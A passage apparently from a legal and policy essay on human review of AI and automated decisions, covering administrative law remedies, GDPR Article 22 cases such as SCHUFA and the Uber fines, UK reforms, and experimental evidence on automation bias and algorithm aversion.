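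Allan Yorston still lost, because the ministry had corrected the errors by then. In July, the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused him a further appeal because he had already achieved everything the case could give him (*Yorston v Attorney-General*, 2026).

The two rulings are compatible because the Australian judges considered whether an official had used a particular power, while the New Zealand judges considered whether a court could examine the output. The Australian ruling left the risk of faulty software largely with the taxpayer, whereas the New Zealand ruling made the ministry responsible. The New Zealand approach suits AI better because a public body cannot escape review by showing that none of its staff was paying attention.

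### The American test and the opaque model

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside federal agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious". An agency must use reasoning to reach its decision. It may not entirely ignore an important aspect of the problem or rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. The humanities grants ruling left open how this test applies to AI.

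The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* argues that an agency using an opaque model cannot know whether it has met the test. If the model gave weight to an improper factor and the agency followed its recommendation, the agency relied on that factor too. Buying a system from a company can make the model even harder to check, because the licence may keep the training data secret.

Amazon built a model to pick out promising job applicants. The model marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" because most of the CVs in its training data came from men. Engineers tried to remove this bias, but Amazon dropped the project when they could not guarantee that the model had no others.

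Human reasoning is opaque too. The Clean Air Act forbids the Environmental Protection Agency to consider costs when it sets certain air quality standards, but judges cannot see whether an official considered them. Courts deal with this by reviewing the procedure an agency follows. The Regulatory Review counters that agencies can avoid using AI but not people. It adds that officials swear an oath, that whistleblower and civil service protections let them speak candidly, and that freedom of information laws discourage them from misrepresenting their work.

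These replies are only partly convincing. The oath and the protections still cover staff who use AI, so they lose their force mainly when staff stop examining the output. Agencies also choose to use statistical models and outside consultants, and nobody regards that choice as arbitrary in itself. Oxford Law Blogs (2017) compared machine learning with the weighing and measuring devices that governments have long relied on, and concluded that existing law could accommodate it. The comparison is too generous, because anyone can check a scale against a known weight, but there is no comparable standard for checking an estimate of how dangerous a person is.

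A model is easier to examine than an official in one respect. An agency can run the same file through a model twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the results, whereas an official would remember the first file. The argument that a decision is arbitrary because the model is opaque is therefore strong against an agency that never tested its model, or bought it on terms that prevented testing, but it does not show that every use of an opaque model is arbitrary.

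A judge would not need the source code to see that some systems have missed something important. In Arkansas, for example, an algorithm that assessed disabled people's needs cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems".

### What the court does about it

In England, a claimant who proves one of these grounds usually wins a fresh decision, not the benefit or visa itself. The court can refuse even that, although Sales says it needs a good reason in practice.

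An unlawful decision may stand if its outcome was correct. Since 2015, legislation has required English courts to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one. The claimant in hospital whose savings were over the limit might therefore prove that nobody read the letter, and the refusal might still stand. However, the authority would need to do more than cite the tool's general success rate, because the court has to consider what would have happened to this claimant if an official had acted lawfully.

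A remedy may also be pointless by the time of the hearing, as it was for Yorston, or because the authority has since given adequate reasons. A mistake with AI does not always undermine the result. Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the High Court upheld the extradition of two Romanians even though prosecutors had cited cases that did not exist.

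If one decision was unlawful because of how a system works, thousands of earlier decisions may have the same flaw. Tomlinson and McGurk, in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, describe a case about a simpler automated system in which a government department warned that losing could disrupt a significant part of its operations and cost it heavily. Judges have often said that the law must be obeyed even if chaos follows, but Sales found it difficult to identify a case in which a court granted a remedy while actually expecting chaos. He did find several in which harm to the public was an additional ground for refusing a remedy. He suggests that courts could do justice to the claimant while giving the authority time to fix a system that generally works.

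Many people will miss the deadline for challenging a decision in court. In England they must apply promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds for the claim arose, even if they don't know by then that AI was involved. Courts can extend the deadline, and Sales urges them to do so more readily when the system is opaque.

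## How much human involvement does data protection law require?

The tests in English public law mostly apply to public bodies. A lender, employer or taxi app that uses software to turn someone away is more likely to be accountable under data protection law, which covers companies as well as governments. In the EU, the central rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing".

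The GDPR does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated, so courts and regulators have had to decide. They have generally treated a decision as solely automated when a person merely confirms the software's output.

### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has serious effects on them. The term "decision" is broad. Recital 71, an explanatory passage accompanying the regulation, mentions automatic refusals of online credit applications and online recruitment without any human intervention.

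The word "solely" matters most for human review, because if courts read it literally, a single click by an employee would take a decision outside the article. Automated processing includes *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work.

The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect them "similarly significantly". Ending a contract has legal effects, and cutting off someone's income is significant even if the contract remains in force. A music app's choice of the next song would not qualify.

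Article 22(2) allows such decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion. Other articles require the organisation to tell people that it makes automated decisions and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

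As the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know about it. The court has rejected another possible reading of the phrase "right not to be subject", under which an automated decision is lawful until somebody objects.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

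That ruling came in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts whether people will repay their debts by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts.

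The German court that referred the case was concerned that SCHUFA's position would leave OQ with a right to an explanation that she could not get from anyone. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it, and the lender could not because it did not know the logic. The Court of Justice shared this concern, as the law firm Matheson notes in *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*.

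According to the law firm Michalsons, the court held that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a third party "draws strongly" on to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Even though the lender has formal authority over the loan, an agency whose score settles the outcome cannot present itself as only a supplier of information.

The ruling's phrase "draws strongly" is not a precise threshold. It is easier to apply to a bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score than to one that also looks at salaries and savings. The agency's legal position also depends on how its clients use the score, which the agency may not know.

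Credit scoring could still be lawful under the ruling if national law provided an exception, and the court sent the case back to Germany to establish whether it did. The referring court had serious doubts, because the German provision covered the use of scores but not their creation.

### A refusal within a minute

An Austrian case shows how a regulator has applied SCHUFA. On 17 October 2023 an agent acting for a customer applied online for an energy contract with Unsere Wasserkraft. Within one minute the supplier sent an email welcoming the customer and then another refusing the application on credit grounds. Its system had obtained a score called the "RiskIndicator" from the credit agency KSV1870.

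The Austrian Data Protection Authority (2025) ruled on the customer's complaint and found that no human had intervened. It reasoned that a person could not check the documents, query a database, decide and write a message in a minute. The supplier had said it received up to 10,000 applications a month and could not have staff assess each applicant's credit.

KSV1870 argued that its score was only a "simple recommendation" and that it had no power over whom the supplier accepted. The authority nevertheless held that KSV1870 had breached Article 22(1) by calculating and transmitting the score. It ordered the agency to explain, in terms an average person could understand, which data it had used, how each input affected the result and what the score could mean for a contract.

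The privacy group noyb (2025), which represented the customer, presented the ruling as a win over unlawful credit scoring. But the ban covers only this customer's data, and only scores used for automated decisions without consent.

The authority dismissed the claim that the supplier had breached Article 22, although the supplier had refused the application without human involvement. But it found that the supplier should have told the customer about the automated decision and the logic behind it. Those duties apply to decisions covered by Article 22, so the authority probably accepted that Article 22 covered this decision but thought an exception applied. The supplier had argued that automation was necessary for the contract.

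The customer later discovered that KSV1870 had calculated an incorrect score, as heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent* reported. KSV1870 then checked the score manually and improved it. In January 2024 the supplier offered a contract on different terms, but by then the customer had signed a less favourable one elsewhere.

German authorities have also acted against lenders and other companies that use scores. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a finance company €492,000. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the company's system had refused credit to people with good credit scores without any human input, and the company had not properly explained the refusals when they asked. The company accepted the fine, which the regulator had reduced considerably because it cooperated (HmbBfDI, 2025). In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order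 against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Nobody had reviewed the decisions in those cases, so they required little thought about the quality of human review. The more useful case on that question concerns four drivers whose accounts Uber permanently deactivated for alleged fraud.

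Uber told the Dutch courts that software only flagged possible fraud. A specialised team then investigated each case under internal protocols, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion about three of the drivers. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case manually, but it had not shown that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the ruling as quoted in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. No examples or figures showed that the team had ever contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. BDK Advokati's *Uber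 judgment* adds that Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before deactivating the account. The court thought this made genuine human intervention sufficiently plausible.

The lower court relied on Uber's description of the procedure, whereas the appeal court wanted evidence that it had affected these particular drivers. Requiring two employees to agree adds no protection if each accepts the software's finding, because they will then always agree.

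The interview is useful but not conclusive evidence of human involvement. It let the driver put their case and gave the employee information that the software may have lacked. But an employee could also hold an interview after the company had already decided. If companies learn that an interview satisfies judges, judges will have to ask what the interviewer could have changed about the decision.

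### What the €825 million fine decided

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It was the second-largest fine under the GDPR. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

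The regulator found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or when customers gave them low ratings, and had permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. CNIL, the French regulator, cooperated on the case and explained in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Even the temporary suspensions counted as significant, since a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money through Uber. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

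Uber has appealed. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber argues that most suspensions were brief, that a human was always involved in permanent deactivations, and that drivers could appeal. It also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021, and said it had ended the practices years ago.

Despite the large fine, the case settles less about human involvement than the 2023 judgment does, because the regulator found no involvement at all and so did not have to say how much would have been enough. If the appeal court accepts that employees took part in permanent deactivations, it will have to consider whether their part was meaningful. The suspensions would still be a separate problem for Uber, because its defence of them is mainly that they were short.

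In draft guidance published in March 2025, the regulator argued that human review is adequate only if assessors have real authority to overrule an algorithm and use that authority when a case calls for it, PPC Land reported.

A newer claim would apply Article 22 to decisions that no employee could realistically review one by one. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its collective action against Uber, the Dutch foundation WIE International argues that Uber's automated systems for setting drivers' pay and allocating rides breach the article. The foundation's economic experts made a preliminary estimate that 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset earned less per hour as a result, losing an average of €7,508 a year. Each fare has a small effect, so the claim may depend on whether the court considers the fares together. If the claim succeeds, having a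 person approve each fare would be impractical, so Uber would have to change the system or find an exception that covers it.

### Has EU reform changed Article 22?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of starting with an individual's right. It would also state that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision.

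That last point would mostly affect the contract exception. Under the present wording, a rejected customer can argue that automation was not "necessary" because an employee could have handled the application. The proposal would make that argument much weaker. A company would still have to meet one of the conditions, though, and an employee's token approval would be no more meaningful than before.

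The change was still a proposal in August 2026, when PPC Land reported on the Uber fine. The Austrian Data Protection Authority had predicted in its *DSB Newsletter* (2025) that the EU's governments and the European Parliament would negotiate for at least two to three years, because the package went well beyond technical adjustments.

### The UK's new rule

The UK kept the GDPR in its domestic law after leaving the EU, but its rules on automated decisions have since moved further from the original. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

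A UK company therefore no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent before it automates an ordinary decision with significant effects. It needs only a lawful basis for using the data, which cannot be "recognised legitimate interest", a new category of purposes that the government has approved in advance. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data. For example, an employer that wants to use health data in a solely automated decision generally needs the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

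In return, the organisation must tell people about the decisions and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A UK lender may therefore refuse a loan automatically and involve a person afterwards, whereas an EU lender must involve a person before refusing unless an exception applies. The UK rule puts more of the burden on the applicant, who has to notice the decision, understand that software made it and decide to object. Even under the EU's rule, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention, according to research by the Dutch regulator reported by PPC Land.

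The threshold for human involvement matters as much in the UK as in the EU. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), explains that a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. It planned to keep the previous version available until it finalised the new one, and to use the new guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

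The draft lists some criteria for meaningful involvement. Involvement must be active rather than token, and reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system does not count, because that work ends before the system makes any real decision and cannot directly influence a particular outcome.

The draft also excludes systems that only apply rules a human has set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the point about designers. A strict savings limit for a benefit is a rule that a human has set, yet an automatic refusal under it could leave someone without money for food. The two points are consistent only if applying a simple rule does not count as a "decision", and organisations will be tempted to describe complicated systems as simple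 rules.

### Employers who thought they were deciding

The ICO's report on recruitment, published the same day as the draft guidance, suggests that misclassification is already common. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and many said their tools only supported human decisions. But the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement, and that the tools were making decisions with significant effects on candidates.

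The employers took part voluntarily, so the report cannot give a reliable rate for all employers. If anything, volunteers might be more confident than average that they complied with the law. The ICO accepted that automation could help employers deal with many applications quickly and consistently, and it did not object to automation itself.

A recruiter acting in good faith can easily misjudge how much human involvement a hiring process has. Suppose a tool scores 900 applications and a manager reads the top 30 carefully, interviews eight people and hires one. The manager makes a real decision about those 30 candidates. The other 870 are rejected without any human considering them, even though the employer can truthfully say that a human makes every hiring decision.

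### The cliff edge

Under both EU and UK rules, a person who receives a solely automated decision has special rights to information, to human intervention and to challenge the decision. Once the organisation adds enough human involvement, all of those rights no longer apply, although general duties such as fairness and accuracy remain. The organisation may therefore gain more from adding a weak reviewer than from building a good appeals system.

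Two lenders could use the same scoring model but handle applicants differently. The first tells applicants that software makes the decisions, explains the main factors and employs three people to reconsider refusals. The second tells applicants that its staff review every case, but employs a clerk who confirms 500 refusals a day. If the clerk's confirmations count as human involvement, the second lender has fewer duties to its applicants under data protection law, even though those applicants are worse off.

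Companies are aware of this threshold. The credit agency CRIF told its Austrian clients that their obligations depended on whether they made significant use of a score or also applied other decision-making logic, "including manual intervention". This is a reasonable summary of the law and does not invite clients to fake a review, but it shows them the advantage of having a reviewer. Credit agencies also have an incentive to play down how much their scores influence decisions. According to heise online, KSV1870 maintains that its scores do not significantly influence its clients' decisions, and its contracts require clients to indemnify it.

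A strict test removes the reward for token review. If such review does not count as human involvement, the second lender's decisions are still solely automated, and the lender has also failed to tell its applicants this. The Amsterdam appeal ruling shows that a court can apply a strict test, and the Dutch and British draft guidance supports one.

That reply is right about the law, but it depends on enforcement. The organisation is the first to assess its own reviewers, and if it gets this wrong, it will probably not tell people about the rights they need in order to complain. Enforcement is also slow, so a company can benefit from a token reviewer for a long time. The French drivers' complaint reached the CNIL in 2020, and the fine came six years later.

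A strict test also does not help people whose cases receive a proper review. A loan officer might spend twenty minutes on an application and still rely heavily on a score based on someone else's debts. The officer cannot see the mistake, so the applicant needs an explanation of the score as much as if nobody had reviewed the application.

The SCHUFA ruling may help here, because the court focused on how strongly the lender relied on the score. An agency could therefore owe an explanation even if the lender's officer is diligent. The ruling less clearly applies when a lender calculates its own scores, because the court was addressing a gap created by dividing the work between two companies.

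Legislators could make people's rights depend less on whether a human took part by granting them whenever an AI output substantially influenced a decision. This would cost organisations more and would cover many harmless uses of software, but organisations would no longer benefit from employing someone just to keep a decision outside the rules. New Zealand's review of automated decision-making could lead in this direction, since it includes technology that only assists officials. The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight separately, through duties on the organisations that build and use certain systems.

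### A necessary step or a chance to correct

A decision can require a person's involvement even if that person cannot correct it. At Uber, two employees had to agree before a driver's deactivation for fraud became permanent, but Uber could not show that their work had changed anything for three of the drivers.

The energy supplier's refusal, by contrast, took effect without any employee's involvement, and staff reconsidered it only afterwards. Their review was more than a token approval because it led to an offer, but it came too late to save the customer from a worse contract.

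Under Article 22, human involvement before the decision determines whether the article applies, and the right to human intervention lets someone seek a correction afterwards. An organisation that wants to show meaningful involvement before the decision should be able to show that a reviewer has the power to correct the tool's output, not just that its process includes a review. The reviewer needs to see the relevant evidence, understand the tool's weaknesses, have enough time and be free to reach a different result. These conditions resemble those Sales proposed for English public law.

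Correcting one decision also does not correct the system that produced it. KSV1870 helped the customer by recalculating the score by hand, but if the original error came from a faulty data source or method, other people's scores may still contain it. A reviewer who notices the same mistake in 20 files may have no power to change the model, while the engineers who can change it never see the files. Under the ICO's draft, the engineers' work does not count as human involvement in any of those decisions. An organisation can therefore satisfy the legal test with reviewers who can correct individual decisions but cannot get the underlying fault fixed.

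Article 22 also does not specify which human must be involved. A trained analyst who can see the whole file and has internal permission to change the result could prevent a decision from being solely automated. But if a statute reserves that decision for a minister or a particular officer, the analyst has no legal power to make it, even though their careful review complies with Article 22.

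## Do human reviewers change AI recommendations when they should?

Data protection law gives weight to human review on the assumption that a reviewer with enough time, information and authority will correct an AI system when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people faulty advice and counting how often they follow it. Some groups followed most of the bad advice, others caught much of it, and several also rejected good advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias persists with new AI tools, but its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

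### Accepting bad advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to shortlist job applicants. In each of 1,526 trials, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Names and club memberships signalled the applicants' race, and the researchers had matched the work histories for quality. Without AI, or with even-handed recommendations, people chose White and non-White applicants at similar rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90 per cent of the time. This happened whether the AI's bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Under some conditions, the recommendations swayed even participants who thought little of them.

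Because the applicants were about equally good, no single choice was a mistake, and a participant with no reason to prefer anyone might reasonably follow the AI's recommendation. But if all of an employer's staff did this, the employer would be discriminating on a large scale, even though a human made every choice.

In other experiments the task has a right answer, so researchers can count the errors that people miss. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors. Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors that looked like misspellings or swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors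 than sceptics did.

Doctors can be misled in the same way. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The advice was simulated, so these figures may not apply to hospitals, where radiologists can learn a product's weaknesses over months of use.

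A crossover experiment had more favourable results. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once alone and once with a working AI system, with a 14-day break in between. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. Across the 8,000 assisted readings, it corrected a clinician's error 833 times and turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one 132 times. The researchers attributed those 132 errors, 45.5 per cent of the 290 that clinicians made with AI, to automation bias.

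When the AI was wrong about a scan that the clinician had got right alone, the clinician followed the AI about a quarter of the time. The previous figure does not measure the share of the AI's errors that clinicians accepted. Some of the 132 changes may not have been due to the AI, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In roughly 60 readings, clinicians went from a wrong diagnosis to the right one even though the AI was wrong. None of the clinicians interviewed afterwards thought that the AI had misled them, so asking reviewers whether they rely too much on a tool is unlikely to reveal the problem.

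The evidence in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) is weaker. On 122 low-confidence questions, AI assistance that displayed possible answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but produced no significant gain where it was wrong. The researchers interpreted this as overreliance. However, people did no worse where the AI was wrong than they had without help, so it had not clearly misled them. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice did push accuracy below the unassisted level.

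### Rejecting good advice and choosing what to accept

People can also discount a machine's advice when it is right, a tendency known as *algorithm aversion*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants followed incorrect advice, which the study counted as automation bias, at rates of 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. The experiment did not cover cases in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, which is the more likely failure in an office where staff check only the claims a tool has flagged.

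The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied both tendencies in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task.

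About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers explained the difference and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it as readily as the fair one.

Participants did not follow either AI very closely, however. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice still affected the overall results. Participants without AI tended to favour women. That preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women.

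Participants also overrode the fair AI to choose the kinds of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its bias matched their preferences. Their preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so the generic AI added its bias to theirs.

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's summary for a wider audience, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but the summary leaves out how often participants ignored the AI. A reader could easily mistake the result for automation bias, when the researchers reported algorithm aversion.

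Because of selective acceptance, a reviewer who disagrees with a tool may not be doing the job properly. A manager who rejects a fair recommendation because the applicant is Italian is exercising judgement, but on grounds the law forbids. The decision still has an accountability gap, because nobody can show that the manager made it on the required grounds.

### Reviewers who caught the errors

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or maltreatment to investigate. For a time, the tool displayed incorrect scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that workers had appropriately overridden the tool in many of those cases. This evidence is valuable because the decisions and the errors both occurred in real casework. The workers could also compare the score, which the tool calculated from administrative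 data, with what the caller had alleged.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* found, in a randomised trial of the medical language model AMIE, that overseeing cardiologists usually identified its hallucinations, or false statements. Their assessments also contained fewer errors overall when they used AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of AMIE's responses, but this figure may leave out errors they did not notice.

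Recruiters also improved on an AI's suggestions in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). On a measure of gender fairness where higher is better, the AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The candidates recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 for recruiters who searched by hand.

These recruiters did better than the participants in Wilson's experiment, perhaps because they could search for other candidates, whereas Wilson's participants had to choose from five CVs. The recruiters' hiring experience probably doesn't explain the difference, since Wilson and colleagues found that such experience had no effect.

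### Spanish police and American judges

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a victim of gender violence is to be attacked again by the same person. The score, which helps determine whether the victim gets police protection, comes from a questionnaire that victims answer when they file a report. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) explains that ambiguous questions or bad timing could make the score inaccurate. Officers were therefore allowed to raise it, but in most cases they trusted it despite warning signs.

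American judges have been much harder to influence. In a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial, showing judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what the arrested people did next. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) covers that trial in its literature review, along with Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia. Judges there gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but they were lenient towards young defendants even when the tool rated them high-risk. Over time they used the scores less, and the public safety gains the tool's designers expected did not appear.

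Sentencing has aims besides predicting reoffending, so the Virginia judges' leniency was not necessarily an error, though it would count as one by that measure alone. A judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves a second chance precisely because of their age. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that strictly following the tool would have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to those of others. The judges were using discretion the law gives them, although the article also lists race among the factors they considered.

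By 2026 researchers still had little evidence on whether judges make better or worse decisions when they override risk scores. The review *Man and machine* (2026) concludes that these scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. Brayne and Christin, who observed a large police department and a criminal court, found that staff resisted algorithmic tools. Where the tools came into regular use, discretion tended to move to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation. For example, an employee who cannot change a score may still be able to change the answers that produce it. The log would then show full agreement with the tool, even though the employee had in effect decided the case.

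### Why reviewers go along with the tool

AI advice often speeds people up, and some of the time saved would have gone into checking. In the knee experiment, clinicians without sports medicine training cut their average reading time from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds when they had AI, while specialists hardly sped up. The faster readers also became much more accurate, so the change was good overall, but they had less time to notice scans the AI had misread. More time does not guarantee a better check. Participants in Beck's experiment spent about as long on tables with a wrong figure as on tables with a right one. Those who spent longest on the whole task caught more errors, after the researchers allowed for other differences, but they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people stick more closely to a machine's suggestion when time is short.

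Disagreeing often takes more effort than agreeing. Half of Beck's participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The first group made fewer corrections and let more errors through. They also left more correct figures alone, so their accuracy was slightly higher (68 per cent versus 66), but this difference in accuracy disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis.

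An office that looked only at accuracy would therefore see no harm in the extra work, even though a missed error may mean that a claimant loses a benefit, while an unnecessary query takes a member of staff a few minutes. An office that requires reviewers to explain every override in writing, but not acceptances, gives them a similar reason to agree with the AI.

Reviewers can correct only what they can check. Beck's participants could spot a wrong digit by looking at the table, but many did not know the accounting rules well enough to catch a subtler error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Expertise can help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that, in a simulation with radiology residents, those with more training were much less prone to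 automation bias. However, the sample was small, and the cases were written descriptions, not images.

Reviewers also need to find out how earlier decisions turned out, because otherwise they could accept the same kind of error for years. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on the AI's performance or their own.

The order of cases may matter because people can come to trust a tool that starts well and keep trusting it when its later suggestions are wrong. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build that trust. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of order by making the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, which made no difference to how people treated the next seven. Three cases may be too few to have an effect, or people may have judged each figure separately.

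The order in which an official reads the material also matters within a single case. An official who reads the recommendation before the file already has an answer in mind, and may read the file mainly for evidence that supports it. Psychologists call the influence of a first suggestion *anchoring*.

**Pressure to agree.** Officials can share the blame with an AI tool if they follow its bad advice, but not if they wrongly override it. Organisations can add to the pressure to agree. In follow-up interviews for the Joint Research Centre, professionals said that their role was to represent their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A doctor who reviews claims for an insurer may feel the same pressure.

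People can also be embarrassed to agree with AI. In the workplace experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied on AI less when others could see them doing so. The researchers had to overrule 14 per cent of the recommendations accepted by a comparison group to bring its reliance down to the same level. Making reliance visible may therefore increase overrides without improving them.

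### Five overrides in a thousand cases

The override rate is easy to collect because software can log every change a reviewer makes, but it says little about the quality of the review. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 recommendations and overturns five, all correctly. The override rate is 0.5 per cent. Whether the reviewer did well depends on how many errors the tool made:

| | Tool made 50 errors | Tool made 5 errors |
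|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overturned | 5 | 5 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of errors caught | 10% | 100% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 45 | 0 |

To tell these situations apart, somebody has to check the 995 recommendations that the reviewer accepted. An independent team could decide a random sample of 100 of these cases from scratch. If 45 of the 995 recommendations were wrong, the sample would contain four or five errors on average, with a less than 1 per cent chance of containing none. Finding no errors would therefore be strong evidence against the worse situation, but it would not prove that the reviewer had caught everything. If only five of the 995 were wrong, a sample of 100 would miss all five more than half the time.

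A higher override rate is not necessarily better. Suppose an AI tool makes 50 errors, and a reviewer overturns all of them along with 50 correct recommendations. Fifty people still receive wrong decisions, as many as if nobody had reviewed the cases. An organisation therefore needs to know both how many overrides were correct and how many errors the reviewer missed.

A reviewer who catches every error may still not have considered every case. If five of 1,000 files contain errors, the reviewer might catch all five because they are obvious, such as a letter addressed to the wrong person, and only skim the other 995. Similarly, when a doctor sends an AI-drafted letter unedited, it is unclear whether anyone checked it.

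### What each kind of study can show about accountability

Most of this research measures accuracy, which reveals little about whether reviewers formed a judgement of their own.

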